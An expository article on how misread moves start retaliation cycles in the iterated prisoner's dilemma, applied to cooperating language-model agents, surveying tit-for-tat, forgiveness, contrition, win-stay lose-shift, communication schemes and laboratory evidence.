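# Retaliation cycles between language-model agents that misread each other's actions

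## How one misread move starts a cycle of retaliation

In a retaliation cycle, two parties repeatedly punish each other because each answers the other's last act in kind. The cycle can start without bad intent on either side, when one party mistakes a harmless act for a hostile one and retaliates. The other party, which did nothing to provoke this, retaliates in turn, and the exchange can continue long after the original mistake. Political scientists, biologists and psychologists have studied the problem for decades using simple repeated games. It now also applies to language-model agents, programs that use a language model to read a situation as text and choose actions or messages over many steps. These agents increasingly work alongside one another, and much of the information each has about its partner is text.

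Suppose two language-model agents are writing a market report together. Agent A has promised survey data, and agent B has promised its analysis in return. A puts the file in the shared folder and posts a note saying "I've dropped the survey file." B takes "dropped" to mean "abandoned", treats the promise as broken and holds back its analysis. A, which delivered on time, finds the analysis missing and holds back the next batch of data. B now records a second broken promise, this time a real one, and each agent's log lists the other as the first to break a promise.

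### The game and the rule

The usual model for a relationship like this is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, every round, to cooperate or defect. In the example, handing over work is cooperation and withholding it is defection. The payoffs below are those the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his tournaments, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
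|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Retaliation leads players to take turns defecting, which is also worse than steady cooperation. Over two rounds, a player who is exploited once and then exploits the partner gets 5 points, while mutual cooperation gives each player 6.

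When the game is repeated, a player can base its next move on what the partner did before. To find out which rules do well, Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a computer tournament among programs solicited mainly from experts in game theory. The winner was tit-for-tat, a very simple program submitted by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It also won a second tournament of 63 programs, whose entrants had the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to several properties. It is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does, it does not try to outscore the partner, and other players can easily work out what it will do. Its core behaviour, answering each perceived defection with defection and each perceived cooperation with cooperation,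 is called strict reciprocity.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs to compile again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, so its original victory was likely but not assured. A program by Otto Borufsen won most of the others. Players cooperated in 75% of moves on average, partly because many entrants had designed their programs to get along with rules like tit-for-tat. In a much more varied field of 272 strategies, none of the original entries finished higher than sixteenth. In an anniversary tournament held in 2004 and 2005, tit-for-tat came fourteenth of fifty in the event closest to Axelrod's design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

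For misunderstandings, a different feature of the original tournaments matters more. Every move reached the partner exactly as the player had chosen it.

### Two ways for a move to go wrong

Game theorists use the word "noise" for any error that makes the move a partner sees differ from the move the player intended. Either the player makes a move it didn't intend, or the partner misreads the move.

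In an implementation error, a player makes a different move from the one it intended, and both players see the actual move. For example, A tries to upload the file, but the upload fails and the folder stays empty. B is right that no file arrived, and A can find the failure in its own log. In a perception error, A makes the move it intended, but B sees it as something else, and A has no sign that anything went wrong. The misread note is a perception error, because the file is in the folder and the only mistake is B's misreading of a sentence.

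Who can repair the damage depends on whether a player made a move by mistake or misread the other's move. After an implementation error, the player at fault can recognise its partner's retaliation as a response to its own slip and let it pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Robert Sugden in which players notice their own errors of execution, though their opponents cannot, and "atone" by cooperating more afterwards than they would after a deliberate defection. After a misreading, neither player can make this repair. If B mistakes A's cooperation for defection and retaliates, A has nothing to atone for and sees an unprovoked attack, while B sees its own move as a justified reply. Their records of the game now differ, and neither can detect the discrepancy with a rule that starts from its own last move.

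Much of the literature on noise deals with errors in carrying out a move, or does not distinguish them from misreadings of a move. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, treat noise as random errors in implementing a choice. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, write about misunderstanding between people, but their example is somebody who cannot answer an e-mail because the local network is down. That person can know why no answer went out, so only the person waiting for it can misread the silence. A model by Jonathan Bendor, also in the encyclopedia's survey, is closer to misreading. His players never observe the partner's move. They infer it from their own payoff, which is shifted by a random disturbance, and a large enough disturbance leads a player to the wrong conclusion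 about what its partner did. An agent that judges a colleague by how a joint task turned out is in much the same position.

Even so, all of these models deal with random error. Random error does not depend on a message's wording or on what the partner did last week, whereas how an agent reads an ambiguous message may depend on both. The results below apply to misread language only to the extent that misreadings are random, a condition relaxed at the end of this section.

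### The echo, round by round

Let A and B both play tit-for-tat, and let B misread A's move once, in round 3.

| Round | A plays | B plays | B sees A's move as | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | cooperate | cooperate | defect (misread) | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | 0 | 5 |
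| 5 | defect | cooperate | defect | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | defect | cooperate | defect | 5 | 0 |

In round 4, B punishes a defection that never took place, and A copies that punishment in round 5. B cooperates in round 5 because it saw A cooperate in round 4, then retaliates in round 6 for A's defection. This alternation of single retaliations is the echo. Without another error it never stops, because each retaliation answers a real defection from the round before. An implementation error by A in round 3 would have led to the same alternation, since tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's last move as it appears. The kind of error does matter for rules that also consider the player's own moves, some of which theorists have proposed as remedies.

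During the echo, each player averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, so the retaliator loses too. B gains 2 points in round 4 (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in round 5. If B had ignored the supposed defection and kept cooperating, it would have earned 3 points in every round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit-for-tat is in general not subgame perfect, meaning that its prescribed response is not always the best one after a departure from the expected path. If one tit-for-tat player somehow defected against another, the second would do better to cooperate unconditionally.

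A second error can end the echo or leave both players defecting. In round 6, A cooperates and B defects. If A mistakes B's defection for cooperation, both players cooperate in round 7 and the echo ends. If instead B again mistakes A's cooperation for defection, both defect in round 7 and keep copying each other's defection, earning 1 point a round. *Include noise*, from the documentation of Axelrod-Python, the software library Knight and colleagues used, gives a worked example of the second case. A flipped move in round 4 starts the echo, a second flip in round 8 makes the two defections coincide, and both players defect from then on. Only another error can change this. One error brings back the echo, while returning directly to full cooperation takes two errors at once.

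The table assumes that both players move at the same time. Agents that exchange messages often take turns instead, which makes a single error more harmful. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) compares the two versions of the game. When tit-for-tat players move simultaneously, one accidental defection leads to the alternation above, because half of the moves still trace back to the cooperative rounds before the error. When they take turns, it leads to an unbroken run of mutual defection, because B copies A's defection, A copies B's, and neither has a cooperative move to copy.

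### Why a small error rate is enough

So far the errors have come one or two at a time. To see what happens in the long run, suppose that each player misreads each move with the same small probability *e*, whether the move was cooperation or defection, and that errors are independent of one another.

A's move in round 10 copies B's move in round 9, which copied A's move in round 8, and so on back to the start. B's move in round 10 goes back through A's in round 9 and B's in round 8. The game thus consists of two separate chains of copying, like two messages passed back and forth across a table. At each step a message survives with probability 1 − *e* and flips with probability *e*. If *p* is the probability that a move in one chain is cooperative, the probability for the next move is

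(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

This rule leaves *p* unchanged only at one half, and each round shrinks the distance from one half by the factor 1 − 2*e*. Both players start by cooperating, so after *n* rounds of copying the probability of cooperation is

½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ,

which tends to 50% for any error rate above zero and below one half. The two chains depend on different errors, which makes them independent of each other. In the long run, then, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and the two one-sided outcomes each occur a quarter of the time. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, down from 3. It falls below the 2.5 of the pure echo because spells of mutual defection cost more than spells of mutual cooperation give back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result for general payoffs and adds an unflattering comparison: two players who choose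 at random would do exactly as well.

Surprisingly, this result does not depend on the size of *e*. In the long run, a pair that makes a mistake every thousand moves does no better than a pair that makes one every twenty. Errors start quarrels, but between strict reciprocators only another error can end them, so a lower error rate lengthens the peaceful and hostile spells in the same proportion. Molander (1985) described this effect in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, reporting that the performance of tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels".

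The error rate determines how quickly cooperation declines toward 50%. At a 1% error rate, the formula gives a probability of cooperation of about 91% after 10 rounds, 68% after 50 and 57% after 100. The two players would cooperate in about 92% of moves on average over a job of 20 rounds, and in about 66% over 151 rounds, the average length of a match in Axelrod's second tournament. Two agents with a short task and few misreadings therefore lose little, but the decline matters in long relationships and in short ones where misreading is common.

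The same reasoning applies when players take turns. There is then only one chain, so nearly all neighbouring moves match, and the players spend about half their time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual defection. With small error rates, the average payoff is about 2, which is even worse.

The damage from a misread move is harder to isolate against a mixed field of opponents. When Knight and colleagues replayed the second tournament with a 1% chance that any intended move would flip, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Part of tit-for-tat's fall has little to do with echoes, since noise also favoured programs that cooperated somewhat less than the field. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues call the test not entirely fair, because many entrants would have built in some way to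 handle errors had the rules mentioned them. Borufsen's program, which already had a mechanism for escaping alternating defections, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. In an earlier tournament by Christian Donninger, with an error rate of 10%, tit-for-tat still finished sixth of 21. Unlike these rankings, which depend heavily on who else is playing, the 2.25 result concerns tit-for-tat against itself, which is the relevant case if developers deploy many copies of one reciprocating agent.

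### Echo and escalation

A retaliation spiral is any run of mutual punishment that starts from an error or a misreading. It escalates only when the punishments become harsher, which does not happen under tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat answers one defection with one defection, so the fortieth retaliation is no harsher than the first. A second error can lead to mutual defection, but it does not make the individual punishments more severe. They grow only if something is added to strict reciprocity.

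An agent using gradual tit-for-tat responds to a partner's defection with a string of defections, which gets longer each time the partner defects. It then cooperates for two rounds to offer peace. A misreading late in a relationship therefore leads to a longer punishment than the same misreading near the beginning, because the agent counts all the defections it has perceived, including those it misread.

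Grim Trigger cooperates until its partner first defects, then never cooperates again. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, pointed out that the rule copes badly with noise. One mistaken belief that the partner has defected is enough to end cooperation for good, and the partner's own retaliation soon becomes almost as constant, so both suffer. If a Grim Trigger player misreads a single move by a tit-for-tat partner, each side loses 2 points in nearly every remaining round, whereas tit-for-tat would have forgiven after one round. Even without noise, Grim Trigger finished 52nd in the second tournament and last among the 39 entries that were never the first to defect, because it could not recover from an otherwise responsive partner's occasional exploratory defection.

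The other addition keeps the punishments the same but lets the two kinds of misreading differ in frequency. The 50% result assumed that a player makes both equally often. If a player instead mistakes cooperation for defection with probability *a*, and defection for cooperation with probability *b*, the same two chains of copying settle at a cooperation rate of *b*/(*a* + *b*). When players misread 2% of harmless messages as hostile and 1% of hostile messages as harmless, cooperation falls to a third and the average payoff to about 1.89. At 9% and 1%, cooperation falls to a tenth.

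Suspicion can raise *a* during the game. In an echo, each player sees a defection every other round, and a player that weighs its partner's record is more likely to read the next ambiguous message as another betrayal. That misreading is the second error that turns the echo into mutual defection. This could happen with language-model agents, since the text a model processes before it interprets a new message often includes a transcript of earlier quarrels. If suspicion grows until no defection is ever mistaken for cooperation, *b* is zero, and nothing can end a quarrel between two tit-for-tat players.

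## Forgiveness, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift in theory

Game theorists have looked for rules that end retaliation without waiting for another error. Wu and Axelrod distinguish three approaches. A reciprocating player can forgive some of the defections it sees, or it can accept punishment for its own defections. The third approach replaces reciprocity with win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one.

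Nearly all the evidence on these rules comes from mathematics and computer simulation with random errors. A rule that recovers from a mistaken move may still fail after a misreading, so each rule needs to be checked against both kinds of error.

### How much to forgive

A generous tit-for-tat player reciprocates every cooperative move and cooperates after a perceived defection with probability *g*, its forgiveness rate. Molander showed in 1985 that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage errors do to tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation. The forgiveness has to be random, because a partner that could predict which defections would go unpunished would defect on those occasions.

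Suppose B misreads one of A's cooperative moves as a defection. B retaliates with probability 1 − *g*, A answers that retaliation with the same probability, and so on until one of them forgives. The expected number of retaliations is (1 − *g*)/*g*, which is nine at a forgiveness rate of 10% and two at a rate of one third. Either player can end the cycle without knowing how it began. B can forgive the defection it thinks it saw, or A can forgive a retaliation that looks unprovoked.

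A player that forgives too readily invites deliberate defection, which puts an upper limit on *g*. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting alone (5 here), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating alone (0). A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains *T* − *R* in the first round. In the next round, it faces a defection with probability 1 − *g*, which lowers its payoff by *R* − *S*. The partner has no expected net gain from the single defection as long as *T* − *R* is no larger than (1 − *g*)(*R* − *S*).

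A partner might also defect in every round. It then earns *T* whenever the generous player forgives and *P* otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*g* with the payoffs here. To keep this from exceeding *R*, the forgiveness rate must not exceed (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). The highest rate that meets both conditions is

*g* = min[1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)].

The first term is one third and the second is one half, so the limit is one third. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) use the same figure in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, describing generous tit-for-tat as reciprocating only two-thirds of defections. The limit assumes that there are no errors and that players value later rounds as much as the current one. At exactly one third, a single defection breaks even, earning 5 points and then an average of 1, compared with 3 and 3 for cooperating.

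To see how much cooperation a given rate restores, let *s* be the long-run probability that a player sees its partner cooperate. The player then chooses cooperation with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, because it returns every cooperative move and forgives a share *g* of the rest. An error flips that choice with probability *e* on its way to the partner. In the long run both players see cooperation equally often, so

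*s* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)[*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*],

which gives

*s* = [*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*g*] / [1 − (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *g*)].

Without forgiveness, *s* is 50% at any error rate. With any forgiveness, it approaches 100% as errors become rare. For example, at a forgiveness rate of 10%, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises *s* from 92% to 99%.

The next table sets the benefit against the price, with each player misreading 1% of moves. The figures for a constant defector ignore errors.

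| Forgiveness rate | Cooperation seen | Payoff with a partner using the same rate | Payoff against a constant defector | Constant defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 92% | 2.92 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| One third | 97% | 2.98 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| One half | 98% | 2.99 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

(When the errors are misreadings, players cooperate slightly more often than they appear to. At a forgiveness rate of one third, the true figure is 98%.)

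Forgiving 10% of defections brings most of the benefit. Compared with no forgiveness, it adds 0.67 points a round between two reciprocators and gives a constant defector 0.4. Raising the rate to one third adds only another 0.06 between reciprocators but gives the defector another 0.93. One third is the most a player can safely forgive, and it is the best rate only where defectors are rare. If constant defectors make up more than about a fifth of a reciprocator's partners, and the other reciprocators forgive at the same rate as it does, it earns more by forgiving 10% of defections than by forgiving one third.

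Generous players do badly among defectors, so whether they can spread is a separate question. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated the evolution of mixed populations of error-prone players. Cooperation could not start without a small share of tit-for-tat players, but then a more generous rule took over, one that always returned cooperation and occasionally forgave defection.

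A program with a fixed forgiveness rate is as likely to forgive a constant defector as a long-standing partner. Some entrants in Axelrod's second tournament had already tried to distinguish the two. Danny Champion's program, as Knight and colleagues describe it, cooperated for ten moves and played tit-for-tat for fifteen. After that, it punished a defection only if the partner's overall cooperation rate was below 60%, and even then with a probability that depended on how low the rate was. From then on, it would never punish a reliably cooperative partner for an isolated misreading. A constant defector would exploit it for ten rounds and then earn 1 point a round, averaging about 1.26 points a round over a 151-round match.

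The weakness of such a rule is its threshold. A partner that cooperated just over 60% of the time could defect in nearly two rounds out of five without being punished, earning about 3.8 points a round to Champion's 1.8. Champion came second in the original tournament but twelfth in the replays by Knight and colleagues, who corrected a bug in the surviving code. Neither tournament included noise, so we can infer little from these rankings about how Champion would perform with it.

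### When every misreading is hostile

The formula for *s* assumes that players mistake defection for cooperation as often as the reverse. An agent that reads messages suspiciously mostly mistakes cooperation for defection. If *a* is again the probability of reading cooperation as defection, and *b* is the probability of the reverse, strict reciprocators cooperate at the rate *b*/(*a* + *b*), which falls to zero when all their mistakes are of the first kind.

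Forgiveness supplies an exit that doesn't depend on a lucky error. If *c* is the probability that a player actually cooperates, its partner sees cooperation with probability (1 − *a*)*c* + *b*(1 − *c*) and forgives a share *g* of the rest. The long-run rate is then

*c* = [*g* + (1 − *g*)*b*] / [1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *a* − *b*)].

When *a* = 5% and *b* = 0, two players with a forgiveness rate of one third cooperate in 91% of moves and earn about 2.90 points a round, while strict reciprocators end up earning 1. A forgiveness rate of 10% works much less well than it did with symmetric errors, and cooperation falls to 69%. If players misread a fifth of cooperative moves as hostile, they cooperate only 71% of the time even with a forgiveness rate of one third. More biased readings require more forgiveness, but a rate above one third rewards defectors.

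These calculations assume that each misreading is independent of the others and of the history of the game, an assumption that language could easily violate. Suppose A uses the phrase "dropped the file" in every message and B misreads it every time. B then sees a defection every round and cooperates only when it forgives, which is a third of the time. A reads B correctly and forgives a third of B's defections, so it cooperates 56% of the time. A averages 1.59 points a round and B 2.70. Forgiveness reduces the retaliation, but ending it would require a change in A's wording or B's reading, because B misreads A again every round.

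According to *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), a comment in the *American Sociological Review*, Peter Kollock (1993) simulated repeated games among a diverse set of strategies, in which a player's contribution had some chance of being misperceived. He concluded that a generous, forgiving strategy is more successful than one that demands an eye for an eye. His result supports the calculations for random misperception, but it does not show what happens when the same words are misread every time.

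### Contrition

The drawback of forgiveness is that a generous player also forgives deliberate defections. A contrite player avoids this by basing its response on who was at fault. Robert Sugden proposed this rule in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), and Boerlijst and colleagues analyse it in terms of "standing".

Contrite tit-for-tat tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing, and it cooperates unless provoked. A player is provoked when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Cooperating always leaves a player in good standing. Defecting leaves it in bad standing unless it was provoked.

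Suppose A intends to cooperate in round 3 but defects by mistake, and both players see it. A is now in bad standing and B in good standing. In round 4, A cooperates and B defects to punish A, without losing its good standing. A's cooperation restores A's standing, so both players cooperate again in round 5. Each has earned 5 points over rounds 3 and 4 instead of 6. A constant defector gains nothing from the rule after the first round, because it never gets back into good standing.

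Now let A cooperate as intended in round 3 and let B misread the move as a defection.

| Round | A plays | B plays | In bad standing, according to A | In bad standing, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperate | cooperate (misreads A) | nobody | A |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | B | nobody |
| 5 | defect | cooperate | nobody | A |
| 6 | cooperate | defect | B | nobody |
| 7 | defect | cooperate | nobody | A |

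B takes A's cooperation in round 4 as acceptance of the punishment and concludes that both players are back in good standing. But A did nothing wrong, so it punishes B in round 5, and B counts this as a fresh offence. From then on, they alternate exactly as two tit-for-tat players would, averaging 2.5 points.

Boerlijst and colleagues also tested a stricter variant called Remorse, which cooperates only if the player is in bad standing or both players cooperated in the previous round. It recovers from a mistaken defection, but a misreading starts a cycle that includes spells of mutual defection and averages 1.75 points, worse than the ordinary echo.

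Adding some generosity to contrition would solve the problem, with the usual drawback, but the contrition would contribute nothing to the solution. If contrite players ignore a share *g* of provocations, the dispute in the table ends the first time either player does so, after an average of (1 − *g*)/*g* retaliations.

Theorists have nonetheless found strong arguments for contrition when players make mistakes in carrying out their moves. A rule is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, no rare alternative can spread. In a population of perfectly accurate cooperators, nobody ever defects, so a player who would respond badly to defection does as well as everyone else and can multiply. Robert Boyd argued in 1989 that mistakes make stability possible because they eventually test every response. Sugden had shown that contrite tit-for-tat is stable when errors are rare. According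 to Boerlijst and colleagues, it also invades a population of defectors as easily as tit-for-tat does, whereas generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do very poorly there until other players have made the population more cooperative.

Boerlijst and colleagues simulated the competition, starting each run with a population of constant defectors and continuing for at least a million time steps. New rules appeared at random, spread if they scored above the average and died out if they became too rare. The rules could take both players' standing into account, and 0.1% of moves went wrong. With a payoff of 5.5 for defecting alone, 79 of 100 runs settled on contrite tit-for-tat or mixtures of its close relatives, and the other 21 on Remorse or its relatives. When that payoff was 3.5, contrite rules prevailed in 71 runs and win-stay, lose-shift in 20. The remaining nine settled on an inefficient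 rule that alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a version where players took turns, every run ended with contrite rules.

These numbers come from simulations in which the players made only implementation errors and always agreed on who was in good standing. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that contrite tit-for-tat cannot persist once players also make perception errors.

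Wu and Axelrod found that the best remedy for errors of implementation depends on the partners. They used tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulations, in which rules that score well become more common. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Once the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation quickly. This is plausibly because a contrite player repairs only its own errors. Two contrite players repair every error between them, but when a partner never repairs its own errors, only forgiveness can end the retaliation that follows.

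Contrition also requires players to keep track of standing, because, as Boerlijst and colleagues point out, they can't work it out from any fixed number of past moves. In a long run of alternating defections, the moves look the same whoever defected first, but only that player is in bad standing. An agent whose log no longer includes the start of the run would need a separate record of who was at fault, and after a misreading that record would be wrong.

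### Win-stay, lose-shift

The third rule, win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, does not depend on who was at fault. A player using it repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov* (Kraines and Kraines, 1993) describes a family of such strategies, which adapt their play through positive and negative conditioning, much as many animals do.

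After the same misreading in round 3, two players using the simple version recover within three rounds.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's payoff | B's payoff | What the players do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 (B believes 0) | A stays, B shifts |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 | A shifts, B stays |
| 5 | defect | defect | 1 | 1 | both shift |
| 6 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | both stay |

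After the mutual defection in round 5, a tit-for-tat player would defect again, while a win-stay, lose-shift player switches to cooperation. Both players see the same bad outcome, so both return to cooperation, although they would still disagree about who defected first. The trace depends on B acting on the payoff it believes it earned. If B could check its actual payoff in round 3, it would find 3 points and have no reason to shift.

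A mistaken defection leads to an even shorter conflict. If A defects by accident in round 3, it earns 5 points and stays with defection, while B earns nothing and shifts, so both defect in round 4. Both cooperate in round 5.

When each player misreads 1% of moves at random, a pair using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates 97% of the time and averages 2.95 points, slightly less than generous players with a forgiveness rate of one third. If the players instead misread 5% of cooperative moves as defections and never misread defections, they cooperate 88% of the time and average 2.80 points, compared with 91% and 2.90 for the generous pair. The rule therefore withstands hostile misreadings too, as long as they are independent.

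Only the player that did nothing wrong loses points while the two return to cooperation. In the table, B makes the error and earns 6 points over rounds 4 and 5, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, while A earns 1. A player that defects on purpose also gets 5 points and then 1, so with these payoffs it loses nothing by doing so. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable only if *T* + *wP* is less than *R* + *wR*, where *w* is the probability that the game continues for another round. With the payoffs here, 5 + *w* must be less than 3 + 3*w*, which is impossible for any *w* below 1. These are the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, and they lie right at the edge of the range where the rule can be stable.

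Constant defectors are a more serious problem. Against one, a player using the rule earns 0 and shifts to defection, then earns 1 and shifts back to cooperation. It averages half a point a round, while the defector averages 3, as much as it would earn from mutual cooperation. A forgiveness rate of one half produces the same averages.

Nowak and Sigmund nevertheless reported that the rule did better than tit-for-tat in evolutionary simulations, in *Win-stay, lose-shift outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). They attributed its success to correcting occasional mistakes and exploiting unconditional cooperators. In a population of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators can multiply unnoticed, and defectors can later exploit them. Players using win-stay, lose-shift prevent this, because one that defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 points and so keeps defecting. Such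 exploitation is questionable in an agent meant to work with trusting partners.

Wu and Axelrod judged win-stay, lose-shift not robust, and its results against other rules help to explain why. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated that when moves occasionally go wrong, it and contrite tit-for-tat average only 2.33 points against each other, although each recovers from such errors against a copy of itself. An error can start a three-round cycle. In the first round, the win-stay, lose-shift player defects alone and earns 5, so it defects again. In the second, the contrite player retaliates, and both defect. In the third, the win-stay, lose-shift player shifts to cooperation, but the contrite player punishes it once more. The win-stay, lose-shift player earns nothing and goes back to defecting just as the contrite player goes back to cooperating, which restarts the cycle. Agents from two developers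 could therefore fail to recover from errors with each other, even if each developer had given its agents a sound method of recovery.

A variant called Prudent Pavlov removes some of these weaknesses. After any defection, it returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Boerlijst and colleagues show that it recovers from both misreadings and mistaken moves. A player that deliberately defects now gets 7 points over three rounds (5, 1 and 1) instead of the 9 from cooperating, so it no longer gains by defecting. With the payoffs here, Boerlijst and colleagues' stability condition holds whenever the chance of another round is above about 62%. A constant defector exploits the rule in every third round and averages 2.33 points per round, as it would against a generous player with a forgiveness rate of one third. The drawback of Prudent Pavlov is that quarrels last longer. After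 a single misreading, the player that was misread loses 7 points and the player that misread it loses 2.

### Reports and a shared record

Generous players and players using win-stay, lose-shift end a quarrel without finding out that there was a misreading. If the players can talk, B can address the misreading more directly by telling A what it saw. Economists have studied this as private monitoring, in which each player receives its own imperfect signal of what the others did and doesn't know what signals they received. The standard example is a cartel. A firm whose sales fall can't tell whether a rival has secretly cut its prices or customers have bought less, and the rival doesn't know the firm's sales.

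Two 1998 papers let the players in such games make public announcements: Olivier Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, and *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima. Both give conditions under which sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation. The announcements, even if inaccurate about what happened, give the players a common history on which to base their next moves, so everyone knows when a punishment begins, whom it is for and when it ends.

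In the running example, B misreads A's move in round 3 and announces that it saw a defection. A knows this is wrong, but it also knows why B is about to defect. If both follow a contrite rule based on announcements, A accepts the punishment in round 4 and they cooperate in round 5. The echo never starts, even though the announcement was false and A never convinces B that it cooperated.

This arrangement gives B a reason to lie. B earns 5 points in the punishment round instead of 3, so it gains 2 by reporting a defection whether or not it saw one. If the punishment is instead a round of mutual defection, B loses 2 points whenever it reports a defection, so it scores higher by staying silent, and A can defect unpunished. Truthful reports require a punishment that lowers A's score and leaves B's unchanged.

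The payoffs here allow a simple punishment. After B reports a defection, B defects alone for one round, both defect for the next, and then both return to cooperation. B earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as for two rounds of cooperation, so it gains nothing by making a false report or hiding a true one. A earns 1 point instead of 6. If A really did defect, it gets 5, 0 and 1 over three rounds, a total of 6 instead of 9, so it loses by defecting. A also loses by refusing the punishment, because it gains one point but the punishment starts again.

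With 1% misreading, a pair following this scheme averages about 2.95 points, no more than with win-stay, lose-shift. The reports add protection against deliberate defection, because a player who defects on purpose loses 3 points here but nothing under win-stay, lose-shift. B's honesty is fragile, however, because B is exactly indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A small side benefit from accusing A, or a small loss from writing the report, would be enough to stop B from reporting honestly.

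Compte, and Kandori and Matsushima, work in far more general settings but rely largely on the same principle that a player's report should affect other players' future payoffs and leave that player's own unchanged. Having more than two players makes this easier. When A and B are under suspicion, a third player's reports can decide which of them loses, and the payoff taken from one can go to the other. With only two players, compensating A for B's offence would give A a reason to accuse B, so punishment usually has to destroy some of the payoff.

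Compte also uses delay. Players withhold their observations for several rounds and then announce them all at once. Punishment can then depend on whether the whole period looks bad, so a single misreading is less likely to trigger it, and the losses from false alarms are spread over more rounds. The delay also keeps a player from learning partway through how its partner has judged it and changing its behaviour. But a real defector goes unpunished for longer.

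Both papers assume that everyone hears the announcements and understands them the same way. Language-model agents would make their reports in the same medium as the messages they misread. If B writes that it "saw no file from A this round" and A reads this as notice that B is leaving the project, A has misread the report as well, and the two records differ again.

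## What people do when errors hide intentions

Theorists propose rules that forgive a defection at random or according to who was at fault. Human players who face similar errors in the laboratory mostly use a simpler rule, letting a first defection pass and retaliating after a second or third.

Economists who run these experiments use "leniency" to mean waiting before punishing and "forgiveness" to mean returning to cooperation after punishing. The forgiveness rate in the previous section counted any cooperative move after a perceived defection, so it combined the two. Both can end a quarrel, but only leniency can do so before the first retaliation.

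### Waiting for a second defection

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, recruited 384 people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas on computers at Harvard. In each round, players could give up 2 points to give their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After every round, the match continued with probability 7/8, so matches lasted about eight rounds on average. In the main sessions, the computer flipped one intended move in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when their own moves had flipped, but they saw only their partner's actual move.

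These were implementation errors, so players saw their partners' actions correctly but had to guess whether a defection was intended. Even if two players always intended to cooperate, at least one defection would appear within eight rounds 88% of the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency as the share of players who kept cooperating when a partner first defected after unbroken mutual cooperation. They measured forgiveness as the share who went back to cooperating after starting to punish.

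| Benefit to the partner | Cooperation over the whole match | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 points | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 5 points | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 8 points | 59% | 66% | 32% |

(The text of the 2012 paper gives 17% for leniency at the lowest benefit, but its table has 29%, as does a later paper that uses the same data.)

With a benefit of 3 points, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and players were neither lenient nor very cooperative. Leniency more than doubled once cooperation could be an equilibrium, while forgiveness rose only at a benefit of 5 points. The formula for the highest safe forgiveness rate gives 33%, 50%, 60% and 75% for the four payoffs. Players exceeded this rate at the two middle payoffs, but only for a first defection.

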